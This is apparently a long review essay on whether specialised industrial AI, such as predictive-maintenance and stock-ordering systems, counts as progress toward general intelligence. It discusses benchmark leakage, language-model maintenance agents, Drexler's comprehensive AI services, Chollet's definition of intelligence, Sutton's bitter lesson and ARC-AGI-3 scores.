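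It is much harder to say which of two published models is better, because a better score may simply come from better data preparation. Gupta's *Auditing Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS Remaining Useful Life Evaluation* reports 1,080 runs of three simple neural networks with different data preparation. One choice was whether to rescale the sensor readings separately for each flight condition, so that the model does not treat the effects of thin air at high altitude as wear. In the two subsets with six flight conditions, rescaling separately lowered the error by an average of 4.4 and 7.4 flights. In one of them, the cap and the rescaling together accounted for 83% of the variation in error, and everything else, including the type of network, accounted for the other 17%.

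A good score on C-MAPSS also doesn't show that a model would work on a real engine. *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation* (2026) calls the simulated wear pattern unrealistic. A successor dataset, N-CMAPSS, uses recorded flights as inputs to the simulation, as Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) describe in *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset Under Real Flight Conditions*. It also keeps readings from the whole of each flight, while C-MAPSS keeps a single snapshot. But its engines still wear out quickly and never receive maintenance, whereas real engines are repaired many times.

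Comparing models is no easier with the successor. In *CruiseBench*, Cheng and Miao (2026) found that some researchers used every reading and others only one in a thousand. They conclude that results from different procedures do not belong on one leaderboard.

Prediction error also differs from cost, so *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) judges models by the maintenance decisions their predictions lead to. It uses the complete training records because the official test records end before the engine fails and so can't show all the consequences of waiting.

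### Leakage between training and test data

Some high scores come from leakage, a testing mistake in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. This is easy to do by accident with maintenance data because models usually receive sensor readings in overlapping windows. If each window holds 30 readings and starts one reading after the previous window, neighbouring windows share 29 readings. If a researcher assigns windows to training and test sets at random, almost every test window has a near-copy in the training set.

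Shamim and colleagues measured the effect on NASA's data from a bearing test. The model had to identify which stage of the bearing's life a window came from. With randomly assigned windows, it was right 99.9% of the time. When the researchers first cut the record into separate chunks and kept each chunk entirely in one set, accuracy fell to 30%, about what guessing would achieve. The low figure partly reflects the small amount of data, and it varied from 20% to 60% between training runs. Still, the 99.9% was not evidence that the model could recognise wear.

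Even separate chunks may not be enough, because they can come from the same machine and the model may learn that machine's peculiarities. For bearings, *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) recommends keeping related measurements, such as those from one bearing, together in either the training set or the test set. *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling* (2026) does this with C-MAPSS, assigning whole engines to training or testing. Shamim and colleagues split those data by chunk, so their 84% accuracy at identifying stages of engine wear may overstate how well their model would do on a new engine.

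NASA's official test set uses different engines from the training set, but Ramasso and Saxena found that many of the 40 publications they reviewed didn't use the test set as intended, and several relied only on the training records.

### Time-series models trained on many kinds of signal

One recent response to the shortage of data is to train a forecasting model on a large collection of unrelated signals, such as electricity use, traffic and weather. The model learns to predict how each series continues. It can then use a few hundred readings from an unfamiliar pump to forecast the next ones without further training. Engineers can also fine-tune it by training it a little more on data from their own machines.

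Forecasting helps most with anomaly detection. If the model forecasts a bearing temperature between 58 and 63 degrees and the actual temperature reaches 70, something has probably changed. Detecting this doesn't require a record of past failures.

Forecasting remaining life is harder, because a model that can extend a temperature curve still has no information about the temperature at which a particular bearing will seize. Batteries are easier, because engineers can define the end of life as a fixed loss of capacity and read off when the forecast reaches it. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes two pretrained models, Chronos and TTM, among its battery tools, alongside older methods including a straight-line fit, a formula for capacity loss and a network trained on other batteries.

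These models don't fit neatly into either of the two main kinds of system, because they have learned from many domains but can only work with series of numbers.

### Language-model agents for maintenance

The other recent addition is a language model that runs the chain by calling separate tools. It is a confined general model in charge of specialised ones. In AssetOpsBench, which Patel and colleagues built around the cooling equipment of a data centre, a coordinating agent has four assistants:

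- One retrieves sensor readings.
- One forecasts readings and looks for anomalies with a pretrained time-series model.
- One searches a library of faults and works out which sensors would reveal each of them.
- One analyses past work orders by writing short programs.

If a manager asks why a chiller has become less efficient, the agent can fetch its temperatures and water flow, check them for anomalies, look up matching faults and see whether technicians have fixed the same problem before. The assistants' data include 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 fault descriptions and 4,200 work orders from 11 years.

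Patel and colleagues compare two ways to coordinate the work. In one, the agent picks an assistant, examines the answer and decides what to do next. In the other, it writes a complete plan first, a reviewer checks the plan, and a separate program carries it out. A plan is easier to inspect in advance, but it may depend on data that turn out to be missing. In one test question, a user wants a forecast of a chiller's energy use, but the sensor shows that the chiller was off for the days before. The correct response is to report that there isn't enough data for a forecast.

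Li and colleagues extend the tools to the later steps of the chain. Their tools can compare the cost of planned and emergency repairs, choose a maintenance date based on the remaining life, and check a decision against safety standards. The language model chooses the tools and passes results from one to the next, while published algorithms do the calculations. This division seems sensible, because in a small test on batteries an agent reliably solved all five remaining-life problems with the tools, but only one when given equivalent evidence as text.

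A database can also do some of the language model's work. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026), the model writes a database query instead of reading the maintenance records itself. The database then counts the failures or traces which machines depend on a faulty chiller. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru report that the same model gave much better answers this way, though they work for the company that makes the database. A query can't replace a forecast, because it finds only what the database contains or can calculate from its records.

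These systems could in principle go from a sensor reading to a work order without a person, but one recently deployed tool only made recommendations. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes the tool, Condition Insight, which is in early access within a company's work-order software. It combines maintenance history with indicators of each machine's condition, links its findings to the evidence and lists gaps in the data.

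## The view that competence in many domains adds up to general intelligence

People who hold this view see a program that orders spare parts and a program that schedules pump repairs as components of a larger system. They would call software general if it could eventually do every kind of work and take on new kinds as they arose, even if it consisted of many programs. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes in detail how such programs might fit together.

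### General intelligence as a set of services

Drexler starts his account of advanced AI from services, which are tasks that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person or another program, so an ordering service can use a forecasting service, which can use a service that cleans up sales records. Drexler wrote against a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that has general abilities and keeps improving itself.

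A fixed set of services would never be general, because a client could always ask for something outside it. Drexler therefore includes services that develop new services. Suppose a hospital wants the pump wholesaler's software supplier to manage its pharmacy stock. One service collects the hospital's requirements and requests clarification where needed. Others design a forecasting model, train it on the pharmacy's records and test it, and another monitors it in use. The set of services can then forecast demand for medicines, even though the model that forecasts gasket sales has not changed.

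This works only if learning and competence can be separated. Drexler notes that people call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. An expert who could no longer form new memories would still be intelligent. Software developers routinely separate the two, for example when they keep an ordering policy fixed for months while another program trains its successor. A set of services could therefore learn as a whole even if the programs that serve customers do not.

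Drexler claims that a set of services is general artificial intelligence if it is broad, well integrated and able to keep extending itself. He also claims that such a set could reach a superhuman level without a general agent, and would probably come before one. He does not claim that the narrow programs of 2019 were general, or that adding more of them would be enough. He thinks people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it, and that advanced services would make them easier to build. A single service may also have very broad knowledge. A translation service, for instance, could draw on chemistry and history even though it only translates.

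He argues that services could take over the development of new services. AI development consists of tasks that people do, such as designing a network or checking its results, so if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate these. The conclusion follows, but only for someone who already accepts that AI can learn to do anything people do. The argument works best against someone who accepts this and thinks that only a single self-improving agent could achieve it.

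Drexler also compares AI services with companies. Nobody at a chemical manufacturer could do all of its chemistry, accounting, engineering and customer service, yet the company does all four. The fields have little knowledge in common, so different people can learn them in parallel. The comparison supports his case less than it seems to, because every specialist also has general intelligence, and narrow programs may not combine as well without it. An accountant, for example, can see that an invoice for 40 tonnes of solvent makes no sense and ask a chemist about it.

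Drexler also describes a translation system from 2017 that comes closer to the example he needs. A managing component passed fragments of sentences to a few small networks chosen from thousands, and during training the small networks came to specialise in different aspects of language. None of them was general, but they were parts of one system that its developers trained on one task, so the example doesn't show that separately built programs would work together as well.

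Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply the idea to agents that communicate with one another. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills. In their hypothetical example, one agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a coordinator assembles a financial report that none could have produced alone. They expect businesses to favour such networks because a cheap specialised agent is often good enough. General intelligence could then emerge without anyone planning it, either gradually or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. They ran no experiment to test the hypothesis.

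### Counting economically valuable work

An economic definition of general intelligence makes the case much simpler. In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Progress toward AGI is then a sum:

G = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each w is the share of all economic value that comes from one kind of work. The matching x is 1 if autonomous systems do that work better than people and 0 otherwise. If "most" means more than half, AGI exists when G exceeds 0.5. If ordering spare parts made up 0.2% of all economic value, a system that outperformed people at it would raise G by 0.002, even if ordering parts had nothing in common with any other work.

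Some industrial systems would meet less of OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence than they appear to. A maintenance tool that only makes recommendations isn't highly autonomous. An ordering policy may choose quantities better than people do, but a buyer's work also includes dealing with suppliers. The definition leaves open whether a thousand separate programs would qualify together or whether each system has to do most of the work itself.

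Automation also changes the weights, which is a harder problem. Suppose AI outperforms people at work worth 40% of the total, and competition then cuts the price of that work to a quarter. If nothing else changes, the work's value falls from 40 to 10 while the rest stays at 60. G then drops from 40% to 10/70, about 14%, although AI is no less capable. Fixing the weights at one date would avoid this, but the definition includes no date and no way to measure value. OpenAI may have little reason to settle these details now. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's new principles put less emphasis on AGI than the Charter did.

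Even with fixed weights, a domain can add to the total without making any other domain easier. Companies have good reason to start with work where records are plentiful and success is easy to measure, such as ordering stock. The last few points before one half could therefore be much harder than the first few. Each domain counts towards general intelligence under the economic definition, but we would need a further argument to show that mastering one helps with the next.

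### Whether deployment improves general models

Engineers can argue that industrial use in each domain helps to build the next system, provided that general models learn from what it produces. It produces tools that a general model can call, simulated workplaces in which it can practise, and feedback on whether its decisions were right. For example, a technician who opens a pump and records a cracked bearing supplies a correct answer that the model could not get from reading.

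Drexler describes part of the mechanism. Many copies of a system can send their experience to one development centre, which trains an improved version and distributes it. Self-driving cars could pool millions of miles of experience a day in this way and become better at driving. But the engineering argument also requires experience from one kind of work to improve a model's performance at other kinds, which depends on how well skills transfer.

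Records from Amazon, JD.com and Alibaba were used to train policies for ordering stock, so the results don't show whether training a general model on industrial work makes it better at other work. Simulated workplaces for language models do exist, such as Patel and colleagues' data-centre maintenance tasks. These tasks measure how well agents use tools, and a developer could use similar ones for training. In a convincing experiment, researchers would train one copy of a general model on maintenance and ordering, give another copy the same amount of different training, and compare the two on work unlike maintenance or ordering.

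General abilities in turn make it easier to specialise, as Drexler observes in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, his review of his 2019 report. Engineers now take a forecasting model trained on many kinds of signal and adapt it to their pumps, or give a general language model a set of maintenance tools. This benefits the pumps, but it improves the general model only if the model's developer gets the results back, and machine owners often can't share them.

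### Choosing a service and filling the gaps

A collection of skills is of little use unless something chooses among them and handles tasks that none of them covers. In the pump wholesaler's software, people made those choices when they wrote the schedule that connects the programs. If a regulator banned the rubber in the shaft seals, none of the programs would identify which customers needed a different seal.

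Drexler's reply is to describe every task and every service by a list of numbers, so that similar ones have similar lists. Software can then compare a task a with a service b by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of the numbers in each list. The similarity is 1 for lists in the same proportions and near 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the three numbers in each list represent stock control, fault diagnosis and patient safety. Ordering surgical gloves for a hospital might be (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the gasket-ordering service (1, 0, 0) and the bearing-diagnosis service (0, 1, 0). The glove order has a similarity of about 0.91 to gasket ordering and 0.10 to bearing diagnosis, so the software picks gasket ordering.

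Real lists would be much longer, and a program would learn the numbers from data. Programs can search such lists fast enough for practical use. Drexler cites a method that finds the 100 closest matches among more than ten million lists in milliseconds, and Alibaba used it to recommend products.

The glove example also shows how a close match can go wrong. The gasket service holds enough stock to meet demand four times out of five, which is far too little for an operating theatre. Drexler suggests training the lists so that distance predicts how well a service will perform. That should help with familiar work, but it requires performance records, which don't exist for a task nobody has tried.

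Drexler proposes layers of backup for tasks that no service covers. If no existing service is close enough, a more general program trains a new one on demand, perhaps starting from the nearest match. If that fails, a broader and more resource-intensive set of AI research services searches for a new design or new data. Developing a service for the first client that needs it takes time and computing, but later clients get it almost at once.

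This answers the objection in principle, but it moves most of the generality into the services that develop other services. Existing skills can provide parts or a good starting point, but when they don't, the development services have to do what a general learner would do. Drexler can accept this, since he defines general intelligence by the ability to develop new capabilities. It's harder to reconcile with the view that mastering enough separate domains is sufficient for general intelligence.

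Some gaps may also be hard to fill, however good the development services are. A waterworks with a new make of pump may have no failure data to train a model on, and a buyer whose shipment is lost may need an answer before a new model is ready. An automated developer also needs a reliable measure of success. In Shamim and colleagues' bearing test, a program that kept the highest-scoring result would have chosen the one that came from leaked test data.

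Opinions differ on how much automated AI research would help solve these problems. OpenAI, which has a stake in the outcome, predicts in *Built for broad benefit* that within a few years AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, agrees that AI systems are starting to build themselves but argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence.

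Language models have also complicated Drexler's account. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services") criticises the 2019 report for neglecting foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Its author had read the report as describing a world in which developers train a separate model from scratch for each task. A commenter on the piece thought AI was instead moving toward one huge, unified system.

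Drexler concedes much of this in his review. He had expected specialised systems, but one language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that putting all abilities into a single agent would make it needlessly complex. He now says that language models weaken this argument significantly, though not decisively. He still expects practical systems to combine several models.

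In many newer systems, including Patel and colleagues' maintenance agents, a language model chooses the tools. The model can read an unfamiliar request and may see that no tool fits, so it supplies some of what a collection of separate skills lacks. The system's breadth may then come mainly from the language model. Drexler's 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* calls being a generalist a specialised role of its own. That describes the division of labour well, but a component that can understand almost any request is already fairly general, even if it leaves the expert work to other components.

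### What would count for or against the view

Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental work. The pump wholesaler's software already meets the first condition, since no single program in it can forecast, reorder and reroute. Whether it meets the second depends on how wide the range must be, and they give no figure for that.

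The amount of data and human effort needed to add a domain would be more informative. Suppose a company keeps the same language model and adds ten, then a hundred, then a thousand domains. If each new domain needs less data and effort than the one before, even when it is unlike the others, competence is adding up as the view predicts. If the amount needed stays level, or falls only when the company installs a better language model, the existing domains are contributing little. The company could check by removing the older services and measuring whether new ones become harder to build.

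Alibaba's move to a single ordering network for very different products is a small piece of evidence against the view. The move depended on the base-stock level, an idea from inventory theory that the earlier models did not learn from experience with more products.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) proposes a test for language models, which answer questions about what they observe better than questions about what would have happened otherwise. The paper predicts that larger models and more training alone will not bring scores on the two kinds of question within 10 points of each other, but that an outside layer that checks and coordinates an unchanged model will close most of the gap. If larger models close the gap without that layer, that would support the commenter who expected one unified system over those who expect generality to come from organising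 many parts.

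## The view that skill in one domain is not a step toward general intelligence

People who hold this view accept that an ordering system can outperform a skilled buyer, but they deny that its success is progress towards a machine that could learn a different job. The best-known arguments come from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards; François Chollet, an engineer who designs tests of machine intelligence; and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The three arguments don't depend on one another, and Sutton's is rather hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's.

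### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus thought AI researchers kept making the same mistake. They solved a problem in a limited setting and concluded that they had taken a first step toward general intelligence, without evidence that more steps of the same kind would get them there. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Operations research has an early example. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) cites a 1958 paper in which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell called problem-solving programs "the next advance in operations research". Two years later, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years (Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

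Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The monkey could get steadily closer by climbing taller trees, but no tree is tall enough to reach the moon. Similarly, the pump wholesaler's software could do more and more jobs without getting any closer to learning jobs by itself.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, restates the fallacy as the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the main obstacle is common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing. She argues that the expert systems of the 1980s failed because they lacked it, since the specialists who supplied the rules left out what seemed too obvious to mention. For example, a buyer who heard that the warehouse roof had collapsed would stop trusting the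 stock count, but no specialist would have written that down as a rule for ordering parts.

Mitchell gives three examples of systems that people hailed as first steps: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Her warning looks right for the first two, which did not develop into general systems. But GPT-3's successors are the general-purpose models that companies now use in warehouses. Dreyfus and Mitchell are right that success at one task does not show that a method will extend to others, but it does not rule that out either.

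Mitchell also warns about "wishful mnemonics", the computer scientist Drew McDermott's term for names that credit a program with a human ability it may not have. If a programmer calls a routine "UNDERSTAND", readers may assume that it understands. A manager using industrial software may make the same mistake, taking the wholesaler's note about air freight as a sign of understanding even if a template produced it.

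### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and treats skill as only the result. He argues that most comparisons between people and machines mistakenly measure skill instead of intelligence.

The definition depends on four things. The scope is the range of tasks under consideration, which he has to specify because no learning method beats any other when averaged over every conceivable problem (the No Free Lunch result). Priors are whatever is built into the system before it starts learning. Experience is the data or practice it then receives. Generalisation difficulty is how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems have similar priors and experience, the more intelligent one becomes more skilled at tasks it hasn't met.

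Chollet has to allow for priors and experience because developers can use them to increase a system's skill. With enough of either, they can build a system that performs very well at any number of tasks but hardly generalises.

Suppose an ordering policy practises on two million simulated weeks before it can order gaskets as well as the best human buyer, and a trainee reaches the same standard in 50 weeks. The policy needed 40,000 times as much practice, so its expert performance is weak evidence of its intelligence. The comparison is a little unfair to the policy, because the trainee started with twenty years of experience of the world. A better test would give both ten weeks of sales data for a product neither had handled, such as fresh fish, and compare their orders for the eleventh week.

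The published trials of ordering systems tested skill, not intelligence in Chollet's sense. Amazon's field test, for instance, showed that a policy trained on the company's own records could order well for the same company. Alibaba improved its policy by building in the base-stock level. In Chollet's terms, this increased the policy's priors, so some of the credit for the better orders belongs to the people who worked out inventory theory. The plain operations research rule is the extreme case. It gives good orders on its first day with almost no experience because its inventors put all the necessary knowledge into the formula.

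*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, agrees that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive idea reduces to it. Drexler's expert who can no longer form new memories is a good counterexample, since she would score zero on learning and still seem intelligent. The objection matters less here than in a dispute about the word "intelligence", because whether an industrial system is a step toward one that can take on new domains is a question about learning, which Chollet's measure addresses directly.

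### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from the history of AI that general methods that use more computation end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if the amount they have were fixed, so they build in what they know about the problem. This helps for a while, until someone with much more computing power gets better results from learning or from search, which means trying out many possibilities. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs built around human understanding of the game.

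If Sutton is right, a company that encodes its knowledge of pumps or inventory may benefit for several years, but its work will not lead to general intelligence, and general methods may replace it even in its own domain. Progress will come from improving those methods.

The evidence from inventory management is mixed so far. At Alibaba, ordinary reinforcement learning did worse than versions that used structure from inventory theory, the opposite of what one would expect from Sutton's argument. But part of the difficulty was slow tuning, which cheaper computing would reduce. Sutton's claim is about the long run and has no deadline, so no single result can refute it.

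His argument is weaker where data are scarcer than computing power. If only five of a waterworks' pumps run to failure in a year, a larger computer does not add to those five examples. Simulation can supply more, but someone has to build the simulator using knowledge of how pumps wear.

Sutton's argument, unlike Dreyfus's monkey analogy, also leaves narrow domains a role in progress toward general intelligence. Researchers learned from chess and Go which methods improve with more computation, so a domain could contribute through the methods people develop there, even if the skill itself does not transfer. Amazon's way of training on past sales may not be such a method, because it assumes that the retailer's orders do not affect demand, and many other kinds of work have no equivalent assumption.

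### When the competence came from outside the domain

A confined general model is a different case because it had wider abilities before it placed any warehouse orders, so nobody has to claim that those orders are a first step toward such abilities. Someone could still commit the fallacy by assuming that a model that handles both stock and repairs could handle anything.

Chollet would count the model's training as experience, along with the sales data it is given. If the model orders well after seeing five weeks of sales, it may be a less efficient learner than it appears, because its training probably included textbooks that derive the base-stock formula. Good orders in an ordinary warehouse can't show whether the model learned quickly from the sales data or used a formula from its training.

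Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs his tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is fairly sceptical that skill in one domain is a step toward general intelligence. According to the foundation, current reasoning models can automate a domain if they know enough about it and if answers can be checked exactly. Stock ordering comes close to meeting both conditions, because a program can replay past sales and calculate the profit from any order. Maintenance often fails the second, because repairing a part early hides how long it would have lasted.

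The foundation says that human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by domain knowledge. That seems too strong, since nobody can diagnose a bearing without knowing something about machines. The defensible claim is that people need much less preparation for an unfamiliar problem, and the foundation built a test to measure this.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games have no instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve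 every game, and its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people.

The designers also tried to make each game different from the others. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. By that rule, ordering gaskets and ordering surgical gloves would very likely count as one task.

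The score measures how few actions a player needs. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the scoring at launch, which squares the ratio of human to machine actions and caps it at one:

level score = min(1, h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, the model scores 0.25 for the level. Later levels carry more weight. An overall score of 25% could therefore mean that a model solved every level with twice as many actions as the baseline, or that it solved a quarter of the test efficiently and failed the rest.

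Scores rose quickly during 2026:

| Month | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the foundation's paper and the July figures from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and were apparently still the highest in early October.

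The two harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves, differ in what they let the model remember. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models from different developers.

Memory makes a large difference. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% in July when OpenAI turned on similar features. The title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) implies a starting score nearer 13%, so the 7.8% and 38.3% scores may not come from the same set of games.

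Constantin (2026) also reports, in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. The title overstates the harness's role, because Astra had already scored 62.7% without the adapter. Chollet's distinction is more useful, as he objects to harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of it but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Companies would normally want a model they install to remember its earlier work, so the higher score may be more relevant to them.

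The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-made for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This illustrates Chollet's objection, because the skill the engineers' work produced in one game did not carry over to the other, much as critics of specialised industrial systems would expect.

### How much the rise proves

The scores are good evidence that general models have become better at working out unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize found that Astra, presumably with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that deep-learning systems often could not learn abstract concepts that transfer to new situations. That was a fair description then, but it needs qualification when applied to Astra.

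However, the scores do not measure intelligence quite as Chollet defined it. The test limits a model's experience within each game but not its experience beforehand. It also counts only moves, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. Astra's run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a person's brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game.

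Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, deliberately or by accident. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly named the colours that the numbers in the puzzles stood for, though the prompt had not mentioned colours. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Training on millions of such puzzles would leave little in the test that was new to the model.

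There is similar evidence about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a game with common rules but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used or whether Astra's later result has the same explanation.

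Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers attribute Astra's scores to heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's description of the adapter mentions memory but no advice about the games, so it does not support this explanation. Still, the foundation says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

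Industrial work differs from the games in ways that matter for a confined general model. The games pause until the player's next move, whereas customers keep buying while the software decides. A move in a game always has the same result in the same situation, but a gasket order may arrive in four days, in six days or never. A waterworks can't let a model learn about pumps by running them in strange ways, and it can't undo the model's actions. The games are harder in one respect, because the player has to discover the goal, while a manager can simply tell the software to keep costs down. A high score in the games is therefore a reason to try a general model on an unfamiliar industrial problem, but a poor basis for predicting how often it will be right.

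The rise says nothing about specialised models such as Alibaba's ordering network, which could not even take the test.

The fastest progress on Chollet's kind of test has come from general models, and there is no public evidence that training on ordering or maintenance contributed to it. This fits Sutton's prediction that progress comes from elsewhere, though developers rarely disclose enough about their training data to rule out a contribution. The support for Sutton is weaker if practice on similar puzzles explains much of the rise in scores, because the gains would then partly be skill acquired through experience of one domain. The foundation expects models to spread through the economy in much the same way, as companies pay for data and answer-checking in one field after another.

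## The view that specialised systems should be built instead of general ones

Two groups want developers to concentrate on specialised systems, for largely unrelated reasons. One expects these systems to perform better for the same amount of computing. The other thinks that powerful general systems acting on their own would be too dangerous, and that people can get most of the benefits of AI from systems with tighter limits.

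### The argument from efficiency

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people, the usual example of general intelligence, are specialists. Evolution equipped them for survival, so they find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, would lose to a program that isn't especially hard to write. On this account, people think of themselves as general because they don't notice the tasks they can't do.

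The chess example is more about performance than generality. Carlsen plays worse than a chess program, but unlike the program, he could also learn to run a pump warehouse.

The more important argument for industry is that a system with limited energy and computing should do better at a task if it devotes all of them to it. Training one network on several tasks can also cause negative transfer, where an adjustment that improves performance on one task worsens it on another. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and succeeded because its training and design were aimed at that one problem. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match a specialised system at either task.

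Proponents of this view allow one exception, for a general system that specialises internally, much as the translation system Drexler describes divides work among its small networks. This exception makes their claim hard to refute, because a general model that matched AlphaFold could turn out to consist of specialised parts. The internal division also matters little to a buyer, who would still have one system that does many jobs.

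Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's bitter lesson, but they distinguish relying on a developer's knowledge of a domain from training a system only on that domain. A developer may need to know less and less about bearings to build a good maintenance model, and still get a better model by training it only on bearings. This is plausible where data are plentiful, but much less so for pumps that rarely run to failure, because they provide few failures to learn from.

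### What the No Free Lunch theorem shows

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It implies that no forecasting method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible pattern of demand. Suppose demand for gaskets is either high or low each week, and a program must predict the fourth week after three high ones. If both outcomes count equally, a program that predicts "high" is right half the time, and so is one that predicts "low". The same is true of longer records.

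Wolpert and Macready's version concerns search, in which a program tries out possible solutions and sees how good each one is:

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

The sums run over every possible problem f. Here a and b are any two search methods, m is the number of different solutions each has tried, and d is a particular series of results. If every problem counts equally, both methods are equally likely to produce any given series of results, so neither is better on average.

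The average includes a great many problems that don't occur in practice. If each week's demand is recorded as high or low, a year can follow about 4.5 quadrillion patterns, nearly all of which look like random noise. Real demand is shaped by seasons, trends and buying habits. A method that assumes these regularities will predict demand in real warehouses better than a coin toss, but will do worse than a coin toss on records that no warehouse would produce.

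The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs some assumptions about its tasks, but those assumptions can be broad. The assumption that next week will probably resemble this week helps predict demand for gaskets, bearing temperatures and electricity demand. A model built only to forecast gasket demand also does no better than chance when averaged over every conceivable pattern, so the theorem is no reason to prefer it to a general one.

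Goldfeder and colleagues offer a second version of the argument, based on energy. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy E equally among n tasks, each task gets E/n, which approaches zero as n grows. This version is separate from the theorem, which doesn't involve energy, and it assumes that work on one task contributes nothing to the others.

Suppose a company wants forecasts for 100 products. Learning what all the products have in common takes 90 units of computing, and learning what is specific to each takes 10. A hundred separate models would use 100 × (90 + 10) = 10,000 units, while a shared model would use 90 + 100 × 10 = 1,090. If the figures were reversed, with 10 units for the common part and 90 for each product, the shared model would use 9,010 units. That saves only about 10%, and a little negative transfer could make the shared model the worse choice.

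The choice therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. Alibaba's ordering network is consistent with this, because one network now covers products that used to need separate models. It is less obvious that diagnosing a bearing has much in common with reading an invoice. Still, the breadth of language models suggests that dissimilar tasks share more than Drexler and many others expected.

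### Whether human intelligence is general

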